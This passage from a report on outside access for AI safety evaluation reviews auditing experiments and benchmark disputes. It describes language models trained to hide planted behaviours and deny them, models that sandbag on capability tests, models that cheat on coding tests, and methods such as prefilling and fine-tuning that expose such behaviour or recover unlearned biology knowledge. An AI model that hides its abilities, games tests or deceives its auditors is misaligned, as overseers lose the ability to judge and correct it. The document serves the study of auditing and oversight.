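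Staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is much weaker evidence, because it comes from informal polls and interviews. METR had been sceptical of such figures in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report using non-public documents. METR (2026) objected that the report's staff survey was too small and poorly framed, and cited its own earlier research showing that people judge such effects badly. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk.

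Some of the most useful tests still need only public models. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assesses publicly available models on longer and more open-ended tasks than METR's earlier set. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An outside group with a budget and expert judges could run both tests without a developer's help. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic was for well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence that the company's unreleased models have improved as quickly at work that needs judgement.

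## Experiments that compare auditors with different access

Invited evaluators have found problems that customers could not have seen, but their reports rarely show how much the extra access contributed, because nobody ran the same investigation without it. Controlled experiments can show this. Researchers plant a hidden behaviour in an open-weight model and ask auditors with different tools to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often auditors find it with each tool.

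Four studies from 2025 and 2026 took this approach or a close variant. In two of them, the best tools only sent text to the model and read its replies. In the other two, retraining the model revealed abilities that prompting had missed.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

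Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appeared in almost every conversation. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in particular situations. The team made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from documents that described it, and two from example conversations. The team then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

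The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each target model in each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

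Three of the extra tools changed the form of the prompt:

- With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model has to continue from there.
- With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- With text completion, the model continues a piece of text outside any chat.

Each of these came in two versions. In the basic version, the agent wrote its own prompts. In the version the team calls "scaffolded", a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the tool ran them all and returned the results.

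| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Basic prompting tools (three) | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Assisted prompting tools (three) | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| White-box tools (five) | About 35% on average |

The white-box average is calculated from the results that Sheshadri and colleagues give for each group of models. It combines tools with widely different success rates. The worst white-box tool changed the model's activations to make it more honest, and agents that used it succeeded in only 22.3 percent of runs. The other four averaged between 38 and 39 percent, slightly better than chat alone.

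### Why prompting did best

The basic prompting tools did not help, so the advantage came from the number and variety of prompts. Agents that had the basic text-completion tool did not use it at all in two-thirds of their runs. One request to the assisted version produced up to 100 replies.

One model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. With assisted user sampling, the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

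Text completion also suited the half of the models that had learned from documents, probably because continuing a document resembles that training. Agents with the assisted version succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups trained this way. Their overall rate was 58.0 percent, which implies only about 31 percent on the models that had learned from conversations. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

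White-box tools had some successes too. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because features in the model's activations pointed to regulation and the agent then asked about it. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. Two of the assisted prompting tools each led to 15 successful runs.

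The study's design put the white-box tools at a disadvantage. Three of the five gave the agent a fixed report on the model's activations for 50 general prompts, so the agent could not use them to investigate its own questions, whereas the assisted prompting tools accepted a hint about what to look for. A human expert with the weights would examine whatever looked suspicious, so the study probably understates what reading activations can add.

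Prefilling, user sampling and text completion are black-box in the sense that they involve only inputs and outputs. But customers of closed chat models often can't use them, because the company controls how a conversation is formatted. By the stricter definition of access, the best tools in AuditBench were therefore grey-box, and the 35.5 percent for chat alone is the result that applies to ordinary customers. A developer could raise that figure considerably by giving auditors control over the prompt format, without showing them any weights.

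### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by having another model judge whether the tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three explanations for it.

In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues say that agents often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat. Agents also used tools badly; when they could write the start of the model's reply, they often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

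A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they spent their questions on ideas taken from Petri. They were better at noticing a model that agreed with users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, versus 17 with chat alone) but worse at finding a strong concern for animal welfare (37 runs, versus 60 with chat alone). Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resembled. The honesty tool made models confess to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

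The third explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

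The gap may shrink with better agents, as the team expects, because they might make better use of the white-box tools. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the team ran the experiment, so the results are a better guide to what a cheap automated audit can find in 2026 than to the lasting value of white-box access.

### Secrets that a model will not admit

In a smaller study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The first, based on Gemma 2 9B, gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The second, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed an instruction that appeared in the prompt in encoded form. The third, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answered as though it knew the user's gender.

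The auditor was always a smaller model than the target, to imitate checking a system more capable than the checker. It was told what kind of secret to look for and was usually given one reply and the tool's output. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling were the most effective tools. Prefilling makes the reply begin with "My secret is:", and the model often continues with the secret. Both tools succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the encoded instruction and with gender, which a random guess gets right half the time. Neither worked well on the secret word, although asking for the word in another language helped.

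White-box tools also improved the auditor's guesses about the instruction and the gender, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations at that moment. On ordinary requests that the model has to use the secret to answer, the white-box tools clearly helped in most settings. An auditor who reads activations therefore has to find a question that makes the model use the secret, which is much easier when the auditor already knows what kind of secret to look for.

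### The UK institute's sandbagging game

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. It matters because developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what the model can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities on some tests. A blue team of auditors had to identify which models were sandbagging.

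The researchers describe each team as three or four people, though they list five auditors for the main game in their contributions. In phase one, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could give the models any prompt, read their answers and study their activations. In phase two, they had another 80 hours and could also retrain the models. They could compare each model with a small reference model that they knew was not hiding anything.

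To win, they had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90 percent chance of sandbagging and each benign one at most 50 percent. These were their estimates:

| Model | What it really did | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
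| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one of the five models in phase one and two in phase two. A team guessing by coin toss would have about a 19 percent chance of getting at most one right, so a single game with five models can't show whether the auditors did worse than guessing. The rules also rewarded extreme estimates, so the auditors probably overstated their confidence. The game is more useful as a record of how each method helped or misled them.

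**Reading answers and trying prompts** misled the auditors most. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model, and the auditors wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They also looked for prompts that would sharply improve a model's score, but some benign models improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and some improved after prompts unrelated to the task. Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of it on a reasoning test where it was not hiding anything. However, they also rated it 75 percent likely to be sandbagging on the hacking test, where it was.

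**Probes** gave the best evidence in phase one. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, in this case to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Probe scores were high for Cedar on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the auditors did not rely on the probes, because some had failed or given false alarms and the auditors could not tell whether the others were detecting deception or something else. They had evidence against Cedar and still cleared it, which is a human version of the tool-to-agent gap.

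**Retraining** changed the auditors' verdict on Cedar. For each test they tried, the auditors trained the model on one question from that test, with a correct answer written by a stronger model. If a model already has an ability, a single example may be enough to bring it out. Cedar's scores rose sharply, to above its real level. Retraining also correctly made the auditors less suspicious of Maple. They ran out of time before they could retrain Yew.

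But retraining led the auditors to drop the correct verdict on Oak. They had no time to set up retraining for the hacking test, and training Oak on two other tests did not improve its hacking score. After the game, the researchers retrained Oak on one example from the hacking test, and its score rose by 35 percentage points, more than the 13 or so it had been hiding. They believe this would have persuaded the auditors, and that retraining Yew would probably have cleared it. With more time, the auditors might therefore have got four of the five right, but the researchers made this estimate already knowing the answers.

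### Why false alarms were so common

All three benign models raised false alarms. Maple sometimes switched languages while it reasoned, and Baobab used too many double negatives, which triggered the probes. Yew was secretly the small reference model. Its mistakes were normal for a weak model, but the auditors found them suspicious because they thought Yew was more capable.

Retraining reduced false alarms but did not remove them. Baobab improved by 10 points on a science test after retraining on one example, so the auditors continued to suspect it. The reference model also improved by 10 points on another test. Many models do better after a little extra training even if they were not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can retrain it and measure the result,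 without deciding whether the original low score was deliberate.

False alarms would matter more in real audits if few models hide abilities. Suppose one model in 100 does, and a test catches 90 percent of such models but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. Among 100 models, it would flag about 11, and only one of them would be hiding abilities. A developer could reasonably reject such evidence. The game understates this problem because two of its five models were sandbagging.

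### Retraining to find what a model still knows

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much testers miss when they can only send prompts. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. The team applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions of the model from each, and added one version that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

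They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which change the model's activations or weights. They scored the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that could serve both research and weapons. The original model answered 70 percent correctly. The table gives the scores for the best version from four of the eight methods:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
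|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester with only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked almost perfectly, but retraining brought most of the knowledge back within 16 training steps. TAR resisted best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model could hardly write fluently.

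On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. In a stricter check, team members at the UK institute used a private prompt attack that their co-authors could not see, and fine-tuning still matched or beat it on 60 models. Results from tampering also improved predictions of the worst result that prompt attacks would produce. With four attacks as predictors, adding tampering raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

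The unlearning more likely hid the knowledge than erased it. The attacks used no more than 128 examples, and no model in the benchmark scored above 71 percent after tampering, which is about what the original model scored. Some of the recovered knowledge could still have been new, because the fine-tuning used biology papers.

Che and colleagues see fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might one day achieve. It also directly measures the risk of an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain one. For a closed model that customers can't retrain, it may overstate the danger, since an attacker limited to prompts might never recover the knowledge. All 65 models came from one small base model, so the exact proportions may not hold for others. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine publicly available versions of the same model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests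 and one trained to comply with them.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears if reading a model's activations and retraining it count as separate kinds of access. AuditBench and the study by Cywiński and colleagues had no tool for retraining. Their white-box tools, which read activations or adjusted them while the model ran, were less effective than prompting. Retraining was the most effective method in the studies by Taylor and colleagues and by Che and colleagues.

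The studies also looked for different things. An auditor can find a tendency to flatter users by collecting enough of the model's replies, but a hidden ability may not show up in them. Prompting is therefore well suited to finding habits but poorly suited to finding hidden abilities.

The questions also differed in difficulty. AuditBench's agent had to name an unknown behaviour from countless possibilities. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to look for, and the sandbagging auditors had to answer yes or no about each model. Clues from activations are more useful when an auditor already knows what to look for, which may be why white-box tools helped more consistently in Cywiński and colleagues' study than in AuditBench.

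The auditors' skill and time varied even more. Cywiński and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, AuditBench used a small commercial model with a strict word limit, and the UK institute used specialists, who ran out of time after 240 hours. Skilled people sometimes succeed at such tasks. In an earlier game, which Sheshadri and colleagues summarise, three of four human teams worked out that a model had a hidden objective.

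Of the two studies that tested a full investigation, only AuditBench kept the auditor and the time budget the same while changing the tools. In the sandbagging game, the same people studied the same models in both phases, so by the end of phase two they had spent 240 hours on them instead of 160. Some of the improvement from one correct answer to two may be due to the extra time. A cleaner design would give separate teams different access from the start, but would need several times as many specialists.

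The tools that did best across the four studies do not need full access to the weights. Controlling the prompt format revealed planted habits and secrets, and fine-tuning revealed hidden abilities. A developer can offer both through an API. These experiments provide weaker support for also giving auditors the activations, but the probe scores on Cedar show that activations can sometimes reveal what hundreds of transcripts do not.

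### How far planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Nobody knows whether the planted behaviours are harder or easier to find than those that arise by accident in ordinary training, but several differences make them easier. Researchers plant a behaviour in a short, narrow round of extra training, which can leave recognisable traces in the activations. A behaviour that develops gradually through a developer's full training may be spread more widely through the model. Models with planted behaviours are also poor at hiding them by default. Before the training against confessing, the AuditBench models that had learned from documents admitted their behaviour on about 51 percent of test prompts, according to the team's blog post.

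Two of the research teams found that the way they trained their models had affected their results. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two kinds of model with too few unrelated conversations in the training data. This put many signs of the secret in the models' activations and made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the word game. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some of their models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. The assisted prompting tools still performed best.

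Other differences make planted behaviours harder to find. The red team in the sandbagging game directly trained its models to hide their abilities, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that developed the habit on its own might have to decide when to underperform, and might write down its reasoning. METR caught much of GPT-5's cheating by reading the model's raw chain of thought, which no auditor could have done with Cedar. But a model that sandbagged to protect a goal might resist retraining, for example by performing well only when it suspected it was being trained. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that training on one correct example would work as well on real cases.

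The scoring was also unrealistic. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, and the agent could submit ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. A real auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would soon lose credibility. The models may also have had odd habits from their original training, and an agent would get no credit for correctly reporting them.

A model with emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered by accident, would make a more natural test. But researchers could not be sure they knew all of its unintended behaviours. They could therefore check only whether auditors found the known ones, not how many others the auditors missed.

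## Counts of who publishes safety findings and with what access

Experiments with planted behaviours show which tools work under set conditions, but not which tools outside researchers usually have or what they study with them. To find that out, several teams have counted published papers, developers' reports and policies for reporting flaws.

### Access in safety papers up to 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted safety papers by how the researchers had accessed the models they studied. They started with safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, a London start-up. They then added papers that cited these and removed any whose abstracts did not meet their relevance criteria. That left 66 papers, 30 from the five organisations and 36 that cited their papers.

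| Main affiliation of the authors | Own organisation's model | API only | Openly available model | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company or private lab | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| University | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Collaboration between the two | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Company researchers studied their own models in 70 percent of their papers. University researchers mostly downloaded a model. Only six papers relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations, which measure what a model does. None of the 25 papers on models' internal workings or the 19 on making models behave as users want relied on an API alone. Almost three-quarters of those 19 involved fine-tuning.

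Bucknall and Trager collected the papers in the first week of April 2023, before almost all the chatbot studies described so far, so these shares are out of date. Their method also inflated the share of in-house work because it started from companies' own publications. The row for universities is a better guide to external research, but it contains only 18 papers, many of which probably entered the sample because they cited a company's work.

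### Projects that researchers gave up

A count of papers leaves out research that nobody could do, so Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly at universities, said that whether a project went ahead often depended on access. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but found the largest open models too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Seven interviewees also mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, which outsiders could study only through an API.

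Eight complained that developers disclosed too little about their models. In one published case, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training with human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that the model had never had that training, so the explanation was wrong even though the observation was correct.

The researchers who evaluated behaviour said they could still find plenty by prompting, provided they could automate it and afford enough queries, while those who studied internal workings said they needed full access to the model. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers offer a research API with token probabilities, fine-tuning, more information about each model, groups of related models to compare, and continued access to old versions. They left out access to weights and activations because these are sensitive and the methods for using them were immature.

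The twelve interviews show that the lack of university papers on the insides of closed models reflects what researchers were able to do as well as what interested them. Twelve interviews are too few to show how many projects researchers abandoned across the field.

### A newer count

The best later count covers all research on language models, not just safety. It comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. For each of eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, the team reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. Of 516 different papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. The team also reviewed about 200 papers that named closed models, of which 137 used one.

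They sorted what researchers did into eight kinds of use. Five were possible only with the weights, such as compressing a model or training it further on general text. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly required the weights too. Prompting was the only use that didn't, and the papers on closed models involved almost nothing else. Outsiders therefore still seem to look inside open models and mostly prompt closed ones, as Bucknall and Trager saw in 2023.

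The team decided how many papers of each kind to review, so the totals of 242 and 137 do not show that open models are more popular in research. Choosing highly cited papers also favours older work and successful projects. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 count for safety papers alone. Brundage and colleagues say black-box access is still typical for tests by outside evaluators, but they give no percentage.

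### What companies and universities study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers by the researchers' employer, not by the access they had. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

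To avoid counting joint papers twice, the count gives each institution a share in proportion to its authors. A paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' output and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies' papers on generative AI also had more citations, about 120,000 against 79,000, although the universities published more than twice as many papers.

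The team then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

These and two other topics made up about 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies'. The companies wrote much more about training models to behave well and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now pay attention to research on bias. Their charts omit categories with few papers or citations, so the safer conclusion is that companies publish little on it.

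The keyword search probably missed some relevant work. The copyright list included "copyrighted material" but not "memorisation" or "extraction", so it could miss a study that used those terms to describe recovering training data. The count also excluded system cards, where companies publish many of their test results, and organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

An author's employer is also an unreliable indicator of independence from the developer. The Google DeepMind researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data were external to OpenAI, but this method counts them as corporate. The figures are good evidence of which topics companies choose to publish on, but provide little evidence of how much outside scrutiny each model receives.

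### Developers' reports and outside tests of social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared developers with outsiders in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They read 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

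Sources scored 0 on a topic if they reported nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Two people independently scored a subset of 390 items, and a lead researcher settled disagreements. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Third parties scored higher on all seven topics, and the difference remained after statistical adjustment for the type of organisation, the year and whether the model was open.

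Part of that gap comes from how the team built the two samples. They started with a list of models for the developers' reports, so a report that omitted bias scored 0 for bias. They found most outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a study that didn't cover bias never entered the comparison on bias. Suppose ten developers release reports, and three describe their bias tests in full, scoring 3 each, while seven omit bias and score 0. The average is 0.9, but a search for bias evaluations would find only the first three, which average 3. The true gap is therefore smaller than the reported figures suggest, though developers probably do report less.

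Comparing developers' reports with earlier ones avoids this problem. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Individual companies also reported less than before. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

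Ten interviews with people at companies and non-profits that build models help explain the decline. One interviewee said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said their organisation played down bias because of the political climate. A low score can mean that a developer ran no test or that it ran one and did not publish the result, and the interviews suggest that both happen.

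Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because they cannot measure some things, such as the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, by querying a model. Only about 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned those conditions, and third parties had published almost nothing on them. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully a source described its tests, not the quality of those tests, so the average of 2.64 doesn't mean that outsiders' research was sound. Some members of the research group had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

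### Where outsiders can report a flaw

Charnock and colleagues, citing Longpre and colleagues (2025), argue that outside reviewers bring expertise and methods that can expose a developer's blind spots. The developer benefits only if the reviewers can tell it what they found. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for any published way to report a security flaw to 264 companies, which they drew from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm.

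They found none at 96 of the companies, or 36 percent. Only 48, or 18 percent, mentioned flaws specific to AI. Their policies usually accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model through its outputs (90 percent), and of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a model (71 percent). They rarely accepted reports of jailbreaks (27 percent) or invented facts (17 percent). Most of the 320 public incidents the team examined at these companies concerned harmful content, which the policies covered less often.

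The list includes many firms that build applications on other companies' models, so the figures don't describe the leading developers, which tend to have clearer policies. Some companies may also accept kinds of reports that their policies don't mention. Piao and colleagues counted only policies, and no public tally seems to exist of how many reports about AI flaws companies receive, reject or resolve, so it is impossible to say what share of outsiders' findings leads to a change.

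Researchers may also decide it is safer not to report. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation. Few gave suspended researchers an adequate way to appeal, and the developers' promises not to take legal action might not have been strong enough to reassure researchers. Developers also chose who joined their access programmes, and could favour projects that matched their priorities or posed less commercial threat. Some of these terms may have changed since 2024.

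### The missing denominator

To compare two kinds of access, a reader needs to know how many attempts researchers made with each, as well as how many findings they published. Nobody records the number of attempts, so unpublished failures and withheld findings distort the counts as well as the impression that single studies give.

Suppose a survey finds 12 published flaws by teams with black-box access and 12 by teams that could fine-tune the model. The two kinds of access look equally productive. A complete record of the work, which no real survey has, might look like this:

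| | Black-box access | Fine-tuning access |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | 12 | 12 |
| Attempts | 240 | 30 |
| Flaws per 100 attempts | 5 | 40 |
| Weeks of work per attempt | 1 | 6 |
| Weeks of work per flaw | 20 | 15 |

An attempt with fine-tuning access is eight times as likely to succeed as one without it, but it takes six times as long, so a week of work with fine-tuning yields only a third more flaws. A company deciding which access to offer would care about the success rate per attempt, since it has to vet and supervise each team, while a charity that pays researchers' salaries would care about the number of flaws found per week.

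Withheld findings would change the answer again. If the teams with fine-tuning access worked under contracts and the developers kept six more flaws private, those teams would have found 18 flaws in 180 weeks, or one every ten weeks. That would be twice the rate with black-box access, but the published record would still show 12 flaws for each type of access.

According to Strauss and colleagues, partnerships between companies and universities typically require the company's approval before publication. The effect of these contracts is unknown. Strauss and colleagues also found signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Companies may also publish less because staff moved to building products, so the fall does not measure how many findings a company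 suppressed.

Even a full record of attempts would not isolate the effect of access on findings. Developers tend to give deeper access to teams they already trust, which may be more skilled, and to the models that worry them most, which may have more flaws. Controlled experiments such as AuditBench avoid both problems, but they test only planted behaviours.

Some studies report their failures. Ahmed and colleagues listed the books they could not extract, and FAR.AI published the cost of searches that found no universal jailbreak. These figures cover only each team's own attempts. Reuel and colleagues could count missing reports because they started from a list of models, and Piao and colleagues could count missing policies because they started from a list of companies. Medical researchers have a similar list because they register clinical trials before they know the results. Developers could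 publish a list of invited evaluations, with each evaluator's name, access and start date, whether or not a report followed.

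## Where outside and in-house results differed

Outside researchers and developers mostly test different things with different access, so counting papers can't show what independent testing adds. Cases where both measured the same or nearly the same thing allow a better comparison. When their results disagreed, the cause was usually the test settings or the developer's choice of which result to publish.

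### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, measured two scores for it, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, and reports both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

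The results differed because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness treats all models alike and lets each one carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations.

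OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

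ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning switched off, while in the standard harness it needed maximum effort to reach 62.7 percent. Memory was therefore the model's main limitation in the standard harness.

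OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Astra's score of 99.9 percent was accurate, and an outsider had confirmed it. But OpenAI's table misleadingly compared it with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, but not that Sol's score came from a different one. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large gap. OpenAI's table gives no adapter score for Sol on the same games, but the July experiment suggests that it would be well above 7.8 percent.

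Each harness suits a different purpose. A company choosing a model to build on would want to know how it performs with the features it will have in use, as OpenAI argues. Someone comparing models from several companies needs them all tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, and says it is not claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence.

### Launch figures that changed within hours

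Developers' own results can also vary from one run to the next. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the same announcement and found that OpenAI had changed several figures, some of them twice:

| Figure | First version, 3 September | Same evening | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, rate of invented facts | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
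| GPT-5.6 Sol, rate of invented facts | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploits for recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. It said the 11.5 percent came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. A later version of the announcement again gives 5.5 percent for Sol and 87.8 percent for Fable 5.1. Two Anthropic models gained on a health test, so not every change favoured OpenAI.

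Small test sets explain part of the change in scores. The FrontierMath scores of 87.8 and 78 percent match 36 and 32 correct answers out of 41, so Fable's drop of almost ten points probably represents only four fewer correct answers.

Outsiders can check a FrontierMath score because Epoch AI runs the same benchmark, but they can't check the rate of invented facts, which OpenAI measures with an internal test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in that test. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether 2 or 4.2 percent was the better estimate.

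### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

An earlier disagreement over FrontierMath was larger and took longer to appear. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its new model o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the benchmark's unpublished maths problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own result of about 10 percent on 18 April 2025.

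Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why its scores differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used more powerful software around the model, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290.

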